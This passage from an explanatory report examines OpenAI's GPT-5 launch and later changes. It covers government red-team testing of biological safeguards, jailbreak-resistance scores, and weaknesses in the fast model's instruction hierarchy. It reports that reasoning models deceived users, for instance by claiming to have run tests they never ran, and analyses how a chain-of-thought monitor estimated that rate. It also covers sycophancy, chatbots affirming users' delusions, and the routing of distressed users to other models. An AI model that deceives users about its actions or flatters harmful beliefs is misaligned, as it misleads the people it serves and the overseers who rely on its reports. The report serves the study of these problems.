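Two government bodies, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. UK AISI had begun testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, internal policies and the monitors' reasoning, and switched off account bans so that the team could keep working. They met about once a week, and the team sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which OpenAI used to improve the system.

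UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of testing, finding an attack that worked across many questions required sophisticated techniques and triggered a large number of warnings. Some attacks got through during GPT-5's testing, and OpenAI was still patching weaknesses when it released the model.

Testing continued after the launch. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first invited researcher to defeat the biological safeguards on ten questions with a single prompt, and required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. Testing for the bounty began on 16 September, nearly six weeks after free users started to receive GPT-5. With a staged release, OpenAI could have run the bounty while fewer people had access.

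If one in a million of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users spent an hour a week trying to get round the safeguards, together they would match the testers' 5,000 hours in about seven weeks. Most would be less skilled than the expert testers, and OpenAI could ban them, but their attempts, unlike the testing, would have no set end date.

### The safety gap between the two models

Nearly all of this expert testing was of gpt-5-thinking. That was the right priority for catastrophic risks, but by Altman's figures, 93% of free users on a given day did not use a reasoning model. The fast model's safeguards against more ordinary harms, such as abusive content or advice on committing fraud, affected far more people.

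OpenAI tested both models against known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The table shows how often each model avoided giving an unsafe answer.

| Subject of the prompt | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.937 |
| Violence | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
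| Sexual content | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.961 |

In 1,000 attempts to get around the model's rules on non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking would give five unsafe answers and gpt-5-main would give 66. GPT-4o would give 63, so people who had always used it saw little change. But o3 would give only 15, so a conversation that moved from o3 to gpt-5-main lost some protection. The failure rate in ordinary conversations would be much lower for all of these models.

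OpenAI says reasoning helps a model follow safety guidelines and resist manipulation. But at launch it did not list a request's potential for harm among the factors the router considers, and a harmful request can be short and simple enough that the router sends it to the fast model.

On difficult conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, gpt-5-main handled requests about illegal activity better than GPT-4o, an improvement OpenAI credits to safe-completions. It was worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, and both declines were statistically significant. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual content and considered the violations low in severity. Scores in some other categories also fell, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

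The fast model had also become worse at following the instruction hierarchy, which puts OpenAI's instructions above a developer's and a developer's above a user's. If a model doesn't follow this hierarchy, a user could get a company's chatbot to reveal information the company told it to keep secret. OpenAI disclosed these weaknesses on launch day and promised to fix them, but released the model before it had done so.

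The two models also differed in accuracy. According to a chart OpenAI published of error rates on ChatGPT traffic, 11.6% of gpt-5-main's responses with web access contained at least one major factual error, compared with 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's. The older models had similar rates to each other, 20.6% for GPT-4o and 22.0% for o3, so accuracy improved for both groups of users, and more for those who got the reasoning model.

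All these results describe the models as of about 7 August. OpenAI soon changed the fast model, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares an October update with a version dated 15 August. The launch tests therefore applied to the fast model in use for little more than a week.

### A small trial before the launch

Before releasing gpt-5-main to everyone, OpenAI tried it on some real users in early A/B tests, which give different groups different versions of a product and compare the results. OpenAI used them to measure sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In a random sample of responses, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

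The result matters because sycophancy depends on what people talk about and how they react, which prepared prompts can only approximate. The sycophancy score also fell by 64% on OpenAI's prepared conversations, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main.

The trial was a limited form of staged access, and it gave OpenAI a comparison group, which it no longer had once everyone had switched. OpenAI has not said how many people took part, how long the trial lasted, or how common sycophancy had been to begin with. It called the measurements preliminary and reported only the result for sycophancy. OpenAI was not prepared for the backlash over the removal of GPT-4o, even if it had asked participants whether they missed the model. People in a trial may react differently from people who have just learned that the old model is gone for good.

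### Small rates at ChatGPT's scale

OpenAI also checked how often its reasoning models deceived users, by which it means giving an answer that misrepresents the model's own reasoning or actions. For example, a model might claim to have run a test that it never ran. Training can encourage this if it rewards a confident false report more than an honest admission of failure.

To discourage deception, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. The training helped. With its browsing tools disabled, the model gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. On coding tasks with an obstacle it could not overcome, the rate was 17%, compared with 47% for o3.

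Those tests are designed to provoke deception. To estimate the rate in everyday use, OpenAI used a monitor to check the models' chains of thought in a large set of conversations typical of ChatGPT. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive, and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. On an internal dataset, the monitor had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%.

OpenAI has not published how many replies gpt-5-thinking gives each day. If it gave 10 million, that would be less than one for each of the estimated 20 to 30 million free users who use reasoning daily.

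| | Replies a day |
|---|---|
| Flagged as deceptive (2.1% of 10 million) | 210,000 |
| Flagged correctly (81% of the flags) | 170,100 |
| Flagged by mistake | 39,900 |
| Deceptive but missed | 32,400 |
| Total deceptive replies (170,100 ÷ 0.84) | 202,500 |

The two errors nearly cancel out, so the corrected total is close to the number of flags. This assumes that precision and recall are the same on live traffic as on OpenAI's dataset, which may not be true.

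Precision depends on how common deception is. If half the conversations in the dataset were deceptive, the published rates would mean the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones. The rate must be much lower on typical ChatGPT conversations, where the monitor flagged only 2.1% of all replies. Either deception made up less than about a tenth of the dataset, or its honest examples were unusually hard to judge. OpenAI has not described the dataset's mix of conversations.

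A small change in the monitor's false-alarm rate would change this estimate a lot. The total of 202,500 implies that the monitor wrongly flags about 0.4% of honest replies. If the true rate were 1%, only about 133,000 replies a day would be deceptive, and nearly half the flags would be false alarms. Recall could also be lower than measured, because the dataset may mostly contain kinds of deception that OpenAI already knew how to find. If the monitor caught only 60% of cases on live traffic, and 81% of its flags were still correct, the total would rise to 283,500.

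Many of these cases would be minor. OpenAI counted trivial and serious deception together, including replies that ignored an instruction to cite sources, often when the model had no relevant source to cite. Even so, a lower rate doesn't guarantee fewer deceptive replies. If the number of reasoning replies to free users rose sevenfold, as the share of people using reasoning did, a fall from 4.8% to 2.1% would still leave about three times as many deceptive replies.

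The method also works only if the chain of thought reveals what the model is doing. In results OpenAI added to the system card in April 2026, GPT-5 Thinking's reasoning was easier to monitor than o3's, and the model could do little to control the content of that reasoning when asked. Both findings make the 2.1% figure more credible. OpenAI has no equivalent figure for gpt-5-main, which answered most people's messages, because it produces no chain of thought to monitor.

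## Sending conversations about emotional distress to a different model

In September 2025 OpenAI changed the router to detect signs of acute distress as well as hard questions, and to override the user's choice of model when it detected distress. Until then, the router could easily have sent a short message about suicide to the fast model.

### What led OpenAI to do it

In the summer of 2025, journalists described people whose long conversations with chatbots had fed their delusions, and a few of these cases ended in suicide. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) mentions several lawsuits, including one whose filings criticised how OpenAI had tested GPT-5 for such behaviour.

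In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" and admitted that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but break its rules many messages later. It could also miss danger in a cheerful message. OpenAI gave the example of a user who had not slept for two nights and said they were invincible and could drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this as playful and encourage the idea by asking curious questions.

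OpenAI announced the new routing a week later in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as gpt-5-thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI trains its reasoning models to think through its safety rules before they answer, a method it calls deliberative alignment. It said these models followed the rules more consistently.

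OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) gives some idea of what the switch could achieve. It includes a test made of difficult conversations in which the user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The August version of GPT-5 Instant gave an acceptable reply 25.1% of the time, and GPT-5 Thinking 46.6%. A router that recognised every such message would therefore have cut unacceptable replies from about 75% to 53%, which is still more than half. On messages showing an intent to self-harm, the same switch would have cut unacceptable replies from 107 per 1,000 to 41. OpenAI built these tests from cases its models handled badly, so failures in ordinary use were much rarer.

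### How the switch worked

Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the system in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September, by which time OpenAI had started testing it. The router checked each message. If a message to GPT-4o triggered a switch, another model answered that message, and GPT-4o could answer the next one. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

Turley described a broader policy than the announcement had. Messages on "sensitive and emotional topics", which include far more than acute distress, could now go either to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for such conversations. The Decoder reported that users had identified a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, and apparently another, gpt-5-a-t-mini, for requests that might be illegal. OpenAI's API name for ChatGPT's fast model is gpt-5-chat-latest, so gpt-5-chat-safety was probably a fast model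 too. If it was, OpenAI's argument about reasoning models did not apply to the messages it answered.

OpenAI said the router took the context of the conversation into account, which it would need to do to detect distress. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) uses a script of 30 messages, one a day, from a stressed, isolated and sleep-deprived man. He first describes mildly odd experiences, then asks increasingly suspicious questions about technology, and ends by expressing psychotic ideas. A router that read only one of the early messages would have little basis for switching models.

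### The complaints from paying users

Many subscribers were furious that a different model answered instead of the one they had chosen. *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, by Nield, reported that they could not turn the switching off and that it was unclear when this happened. One user called the model picker "basically UI theater". OpenAI had promised in August to show people which model had answered, but they now had to ask to find out.

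The most detailed complaint came from a user who goes by Lex. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges using data that ChatGPT sends with its replies, including the name of the model that answered. The router had sent several harmless messages addressed to "Nexus", Lex's name for the chatbot, to a different model. For example, GPT-5 answered "Distil that last reply for me", but gpt-5-chat-safety answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me".

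This is good evidence that the router sometimes switched messages that showed no sign of distress. It is weak evidence of how often that happened, because the messages came from one person's chats and Lex was arguing a case against OpenAI, including that the switching might break consumer law. The pair of messages was also not a controlled experiment, because the conversation before each one could have affected the result.

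Turley replied that the switching resembled the routing of hard questions, and that OpenAI wanted answers to follow its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. This reply did not address the complaint about consent, because a subscriber who had selected GPT-4o had already declined to let the router choose.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for not letting users turn off the routing. The people most attached to GPT-4o would have been among the first to do so, and some of them were the people OpenAI was worried about. The case for not telling users about a switch is weaker. A small label naming the model would have left the safeguard in place, though users might have read it as a sign that OpenAI thought they were in crisis. Lex already objected to that implication, and if the router often switched harmless messages, a lot of people would have found the label insulting.

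### The return to the fast model

On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant and said it now did "just as well" as GPT-5 Thinking on messages showing distress. When a user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning, the router would send those messages to GPT-5 Instant, which answered faster. GPT-4o users could therefore still get answers from a different model, but it would no longer be a reasoning model.

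The table compares OpenAI's scores for the fast and reasoning models over the following months. Each score is the share of acceptable replies on OpenAI's hard test cases. The December figures come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5 Thinking, so that score appears in both GPT-5 rows.

| Version | Delusion, psychosis or mania: Instant | The same: Thinking | Emotional reliance: Instant | The same: Thinking |
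|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August | 0.251 | 0.466 | 0.688 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5, from 3 October | 0.944 | 0.466 | 0.986 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.1, November | 0.883 | 0.684 | 0.945 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5.2, December | 0.995 | 0.915 | 0.938 | 0.955 |

The claim that the retrained fast model did "just as well" as the reasoning model understated its results on delusions and mania, where it now did far better. Retraining improved those replies much more than routing could have. But the claim overstated its results on self-harm. In the November results, the October version of GPT-5 Instant gave 107 unsafe replies per 1,000 to messages showing intent, the same as the August version, while GPT-5 Thinking gave 41. By that measure, moving suicidal users from Thinking to Instant made unsafe replies more likely.

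GPT-5.1 Instant, the new default in November, scored slightly lower than its predecessor on both subjects in the table. OpenAI said its early measurements on real users were too imprecise to show whether the model was worse in practice. It also said later measurements would help it decide whether to add safeguards "such as routing to specific safer models".

In December an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that sensitive conversations would no longer go to reasoning models, and cited the safety scores of GPT-5.2 Instant. The scores partly support the decision, since Instant did better than the reasoning model on delusions and mania, but slightly worse on self-harm and emotional reliance. However, the October announcement implied that OpenAI had already stopped sending these messages to reasoning models.

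OpenAI may have resumed the practice with GPT-5.1, although that would be a strange choice given GPT-5.1 Thinking's low score on delusions and mania. Or Auto may have kept sending some distressed users to the reasoning model because their questions were complicated, and the spokesperson may have been referring to the end of that routing. The 11 December release note announcing the end of automatic switching to reasoning for Free and Go users does not mention distress, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

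By 2026 OpenAI was working on giving the default model more context about the user. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. ChatGPT can then respond more carefully to a message that looks innocent on its own because of what the user wrote in an earlier chat. In OpenAI's internal tests of scenarios spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases where the user might harm others.

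### How many users showed signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how many people these changes concerned. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that Altman had reported earlier that month.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
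|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. The suicide figures also use two definitions. OpenAI counted users only if they explicitly indicated planning or intent, but its count of messages also includes those with implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

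To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside experts review its definitions, and searched real traffic for matches. It warned that small differences in method could change the results considerably because the conversations are so rare. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 as possibly psychotic or manic, those mistakes alone would come to 0.05% of users, most of the 0.07% that OpenAI reported. The system also misses people, and OpenAI did not publish how often it makes either kind of error.

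The same arithmetic may explain some of the complaints about switching. At July's volume of 18 billion messages a week, the 0.05% with signs of suicidal thoughts would be nine million messages. If the router switched all of those and wrongly switched one in a thousand of the rest, it would make about 18 million unnecessary switches, two thirds of the total. To reduce these mistakes, OpenAI would have to miss more people in danger or build a better detector.

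None of these figures measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the users would have been unwell without it, and some may have got useful help. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring harm in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. The chatbot was ChatGPT in 15 of these cases, and 17 of the patients were having their first psychotic episode.

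OpenAI's percentage and the Vanderbilt percentage measure different things, although Bergson and colleagues write that their result converges with OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI counted weekly users who showed possible symptoms, whatever the cause. The Vanderbilt figure covers psychiatric patients over more than three years and counts only those whose clinician happened to note that a chatbot was involved, so it is probably an undercount.

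### OpenAI's before-and-after figures

To evaluate the October update, OpenAI estimated how often replies in real traffic fell short of its guidelines, ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject, and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge about 1,800 replies.

| Subject | Replies falling short in real traffic | Automated test, August to October | Undesirable replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
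|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | Down 65% | 27% to 92% compliant | Down 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | Down 65% | 77% to 91% compliant | Down 52% |
| Emotional reliance | Down about 80% | 50% to 97% compliant | Down 42% |

All three indicate an improvement, so GPT-5 Instant very probably did get better, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. Clinicians saw a smaller change than the automated graders did, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the August version of GPT-5. In August OpenAI had said that GPT-5 produced over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. That figure and the clinicians' 39% may well not be on the same scale, but if they were, the October update would have removed only about a fifth of the remaining poor responses, far less than 65%.

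The automated graders score replies against the same guidelines OpenAI used to train the model, so a model can learn to score well in ways that matter less to a clinician. Clinicians are also an imperfect standard, since they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies.

The automated scores also changed between publications. In its October addendum, OpenAI reported that the update had raised the share of acceptable replies to messages showing an intent to self-harm from 87.4% to 93.3%. In the November results, both versions scored 89.3% on a test of the same name. OpenAI had warned that its newest tests, for mental health and emotional reliance, might change, but the self-harm test was one of the older ones.

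OpenAI did not publish a separate figure for the effect of the routing. It attributed the fall in poor replies about suicide to the combination of the better model and "additional safeguards".

### What outside researchers found

The largest clinical test of GPT-5 from outside OpenAI took place before any of these changes, in August 2025 according to The Washington Times (2026). In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Auto, GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT. Psychiatric News reported that they gave each version 79 prompts that reflected psychotic symptoms and 79 neutral ones of similar length and wording, and that two clinicians rated the replies. In one reply, ChatGPT offered to help a user "spot the clues" that a man was not really himself.

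With GPT-5 Auto, the odds of an inappropriate reply were about nine times higher for a psychotic prompt than for a neutral one. They were 14 times higher with GPT-4o and 43 times higher with the free version. The margins of error are wide and overlap, but GPT-5 Auto did better than the free version in a direct comparison. It is hard to know which model the free version used, because free users were moving to GPT-5 during August and signed-out visitors kept an older model until October. The difference still matters because people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, according to JAMA Network's news release on the study.

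Kirgis and colleagues tested longer conversations and, unlike most researchers, used the ChatGPT website as well as the API. Another AI model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, grand delusions or pseudoscience, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand for 20 turns. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour (such as flattery or treating a delusion as true) as GPT-5 Instant. GPT-5 Instant was only slightly better at helpful behaviours, and it rarely pushed back.

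GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. Distress routing might account for part of that gap. If it was active during the tests, some replies that the researchers recorded as GPT-4o's would have come from a different model. Different hidden instructions could also explain the gap. The researchers could not see the routing or the instructions.

Tests of the later models have had mixed results. 404 Media reported on a study by Nicholls and colleagues that tested models in conversations of up to 116 turns about the belief that reality is a computer simulation. GPT-4o was among the riskiest models and GPT-5.2 among the safer ones. However, *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found harmful responses to 12% of self-harm prompts with GPT-5, 44% with GPT-5.1 and 29% with GPT-5.2. OpenAI's own scores show no comparable rise. *Beyond Simulations* centers on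 Ash, a mental health chatbot that did far better than all three models, so a commercial interest may have influenced the study's design. But the two studies could also both be right, because a model can get better at challenging delusions while getting worse at answering questions about self-harm.

*Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that gpt-5-nano was safer than the older gpt-4o-mini, and that 1.23% of gpt-5-nano's replies about suicidal thoughts were inappropriate or harmful. OpenAI offered gpt-5-nano only through the API, so this result is limited evidence about ChatGPT.

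Together, the outside tests support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o for people in distress. They don't show whether the routing helped. Researchers could not switch the router off for comparison or rely on the model staying the same. OpenAI could change which model answered such people on every plan within about a month of announcing the idea, and change it again within days. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API model twice, two months apart, and its behaviour completely reversed.

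An outsider with data like Lex's could count the switches, but couldn't see what the original model would have written. OpenAI could test this without withholding the safeguard from anyone. It could generate a reply from each model to a sample of switched messages and ask clinicians to rate the replies without knowing which model wrote which. It already had more than 170 clinicians working on these conversations.

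## Why automatic routing was withdrawn from free users and what replaced it

On 11 December 2025, the day it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions from users on the Free and Go plans to a reasoning model. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected Thinking from the tools menu in the message box. Automatic routing on the Free plan had lasted 18 weeks. Plus and Pro subscribers kept it until 14 September 2026.

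WIRED, which spotted the December update, counted hundreds of millions of affected users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Far fewer people lost an answer they would otherwise have got, because only 7% of free users had been using a reasoning model on a given day, according to August figures from Altman quoted by Willison (2025). The change mattered most to people with hard questions who would not think to open a tools menu. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users chose reasoning on a given day. If they returned to that habit, the number using it each day fell by at least six-sevenths. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether this happened.

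### The reasons for the withdrawal

OpenAI publicly gave two reasons for the change. One, in its release note, was "to maximize choice". This is hard to accept at face value, because free users could already select Thinking by hand, at least once a day, and they lost the option of leaving the decision to ChatGPT. An on/off switch for automatic routing, which paying users had by March 2026, would have given free users more choice than removing it did.

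OpenAI also told WIRED that it withdrew the router because feedback showed Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. It has not published that feedback. The company said it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved.

One anonymous source gave WIRED a more specific explanation, saying that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because a reasoning model can take minutes to answer. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but the claim fits OpenAI's priorities at the time. On 1 December, Altman had declared a "code red" in a memo asking staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation (Associated Press, 2025, citing The Wall Street Journal). Nobody has reported a link between the memo and the router, but OpenAI turned the router off ten days later, which was a quick way to make ChatGPT faster for free users.

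The anonymous and official accounts may also be the same explanation in different words, if OpenAI counts user behavior as feedback, such as closing the app after waiting 40 seconds for a recipe.

No source inside OpenAI, named or unnamed, supports the cost explanation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* states it as fact in the headline, and The Decoder calls it another factor, but both inferred it from the price of running reasoning models. For a rough estimate of the saving, suppose a reasoned answer costs six times as much as a fast one and the router sent 1% to 7% of free users' messages to the reasoning model. Reasoning would then have added 5% to 35% to the cost of answering free users, and ending it would have saved about 5% to 26% of the total. The saving was probably near the low end, but even 5% is a large sum for a service with hundreds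 of millions of free users.

Either cost or delays could explain why OpenAI withdrew the router from free users but kept it on the paid plans. Plus subscribers who disliked waiting could switch to the fast model in the menu, while free users had no such setting, so a company worried only about delays might have made the same distinction. If the anonymous source was right, the router both raised OpenAI's costs and made people use ChatGPT less, and either would be reason enough to drop it. The number of daily visitors soon mattered more, because in February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements on the Free and Go plans in the United States, and advertising income depends on how often people come back.

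The Decoder argued that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better. It especially criticized "Answer now", a button that cuts the model's reasoning short, saying the button made sense only for improving engagement figures. That seems too harsh, because the button lets users correct the router when it mistakes an easy question for a hard one and makes them wait unnecessarily. But people who press it can't see what the rest of the reasoning would have changed.

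### How a model can decide for itself when to think

Free users kept some automatic reasoning after losing the router. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced in *GPT‑5.1* (2025) that its fast model could now "decide when to think before responding" to harder questions. OpenAI calls this adaptive reasoning, and its release notes described the amount as "light". It credited the feature with significant gains on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems.

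A reasoning model has to write a marker to end its working text and start the answer. When it writes the marker depends on the question, what it has written so far and its training. A fast model can learn to make a similar decision at the beginning, choosing whether to answer immediately or write some working first.

OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-5.1 to do this. One common method is reinforcement learning with a charge for length. If *q* is the quality of the answer, *n* the number of reasoning tokens and *λ* the charge for each token, the reward is

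*q* − *λ* × *n*

In an invented example, the penalty per reasoning token, *λ*, is 0.0001. On an easy question, the model is right 95% of the time if it answers at once and 96% of the time after 500 tokens of reasoning. Reasoning lowers the average reward from 0.95 to 0.91, so training pushes the model to answer at once. On a hard question, 2,000 tokens of reasoning raise accuracy from 40% to 80%. The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.60 after the penalty, so the model learns to reason first. A router makes the same trade-off, but here the model that answers the question also decides whether to reason.

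Moving it there has practical advantages. A router has to choose before either model has started answering, whereas a model that is already reasoning can continue if the question turns out to be harder than it looked. The conversation also stays with one model, so the tone doesn't change halfway through. And if Zitron's anonymous source was right that switching between GPT-5's models forced ChatGPT to process its hidden instructions again, using a single model avoids that repeated processing.

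Letting the model decide when to reason also has drawbacks for OpenAI. Engineers can adjust a router's cut-off without changing either model, but changing when a model chooses to reason usually takes more training, although a company can still set a general level of effort from outside. Engineers also can no longer test that choice separately from the answer, which Latent Space had counted as a strength of the router. And a model can be confidently wrong about a question that looks easy, in which case nothing prompts it to reason.

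GPT-5.1 Thinking varied its reasoning effort more widely than GPT-5 Thinking had. On a typical mix of ChatGPT tasks, it was about twice as fast on the quickest tasks and about twice as slow on the slowest. For example, an easy question that had taken four seconds would take two, and a hard one that had taken two minutes would take four. This kind of adaptation can make ChatGPT feel quicker in everyday use, but it can also increase total computation because hard questions add far more time than easy ones save.

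GPT-5.1 still had an Auto setting that routed messages between Instant and Thinking, so for a month free users had both routing and adaptive reasoning. They lost the router in December. OpenAI did not state in its release notes whether GPT-5.2 Instant also used adaptive reasoning, but it seems unlikely that the company removed a feature it had just introduced. A free user who asked a tricky maths question in January 2026 therefore probably got a little reasoning from Instant, but not the longer reasoning available from GPT-5.2 Thinking.

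### Shorter thinking and new menus for subscribers

In September 2025, OpenAI made the shorter Standard setting the default thinking time. On 10 January 2026, it shortened both Standard and Light for GPT-5.2 Thinking, saying "we observed users prefer faster responses". It shortened Standard slightly again on 3 February.

The January change also mistakenly reduced thinking time on Extended, the longer setting. OpenAI restored it on 4 February, so subscribers who had chosen more thinking got less than before for 25 days. They would have had trouble noticing, since the setting's name and the message limits stayed the same. OpenAI says it tunes each model separately and that thinking times are not comparable between models, so a label such as "Standard" does not correspond to a fixed amount of reasoning.

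Subscribers who let ChatGPT decide when to reason could also get a less capable version of reasoning than those who selected it themselves. On 20 February OpenAI enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, to 256,000 tokens for people who selected Thinking by hand. OpenAI repeated in its later help page for GPT-5.5 that the larger window applied only to manual selection, and gave Instant on the Plus plan a window of 32,000 tokens. A subscriber pasting in a very long contract therefore had good reason to select Thinking by hand.

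On 17 March, seven months after introducing the router to spare people from choosing a model, OpenAI simplified the model picker to Instant, Thinking and Pro. Auto moved out of the main choices and became a switch called "Auto-switch to Thinking" in a Configure menu. OpenAI turned the switch on for people whose last chat had used Auto. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just made it easier to pick the right model* describes it as on by default.

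A change the next day, 18 March, mattered more to free users. OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the model behind the Thinking option on the Free and Go plans, while users on other plans got it only after using up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Free users who selected Thinking now got a small reasoning model instead of the full-size one offered at GPT-5's launch.

In June OpenAI replaced the model names in the Plus and Pro menus with levels of effort. It renamed Thinking Standard to Medium, Extended to High, and Heavy to Extra High, and removed Light. Subscribers could choose in the settings whether Instant should switch to Medium when a question seemed to need it.

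| From | Default on Free and Go | How Free and Go users got reasoning | Plus and Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Selecting Thinking in the tools menu | Router still available |
| 17–18 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Selecting Thinking, which used GPT-5.4 mini | Instant, Thinking or Pro, with automatic switching in the Configure menu |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Selecting Thinking | GPT-5.5 Instant as the default |
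| 10 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Selecting Thinking | Levels of effort, with automatic switching in the settings |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Pressing Think, which used the same model | GPT-5.6 Sol with a slider for effort |
| 14 September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Pressing Think | Automatic switching to reasoning ended |
| 7–8 October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | Pressing Think | GPT-6 Sol with the slider |

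It is not entirely clear whether Go subscribers had the router in the middle of this period. The GPT-5.5 help page describes a "single auto-switching system" and calls GPT-5.5 Instant the default for all signed-in users, without excluding the Free and Go plans. It also lists a limit for Go subscribers of ten messages every five hours after they turn on Thinking. OpenAI never announced restoring the router to either plan, so the page was probably written with the other plans in mind.

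### One model for quick and reasoned answers

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in GPT-5's system card that it planned to combine the fast model and the reasoning model "in the near future". One day short of a year later, on 6 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that the same model now produced both instant answers and more heavily reasoned ones for Plus and Pro subscribers. These subscribers set the effort with a slider, which Android Authority's *OpenAI just made ChatGPT’s latest model more accessible to non-paying users* (2026) describes as running from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro.

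OpenAI wanted extra effort to feel like the same model taking more time, not like a switch to another model with its own style. This addressed a complaint from GPT-5's launch week that ChatGPT's manner changed between messages. It also made choosing which model should answer less important, because most levels of the slider now had only one model.

Free and Go users got GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI describes as the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family. Free users now had unlimited text chats with it. From the following week, Free and Go users could press a new Think button to give Luna more time. The free plan thus also had a merged model, but not the one subscribers used.

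This did not necessarily leave free users worse off. In OpenAI's tests on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default, and 68% less common with Sol. Free users therefore got most of the improvement without pressing anything. OpenAI did not report how much further the Think button reduced errors. An image in the announcement shows the button opening a window headed "Get smarter answers" that offers deeper reasoning and an upgrade to Plus.

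Five and a half weeks after the merger, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers. It gave no reason in the release note, but it may have considered the feature unnecessary once one model could do both jobs. Someone or something still has to decide how hard that model thinks, and OpenAI left the decision to subscribers, although it could have let the model set the slider itself.

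GPT-6 followed the same pattern. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Sol to paying users on 7 October and said GPT-6 Luna would start reaching Free and Go users the next day. *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) reported the release across the plans. OpenAI's late-October help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, still listed GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for Free and Go, so either the rollout was slow or OpenAI had not updated the page. According to that page, Plus includes the Medium and High levels, Pro adds Extra High and the separate Pro models, and Free and Go have only Think.

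OpenAI introduced the GPT-6.2 models on 17 November in Work and Codex, its tools for longer tasks and programming, and did not change the choices in ordinary chat. Its release notes record no further change to chat's default models or reasoning controls up to 30 November.

### The automatic choices that remain

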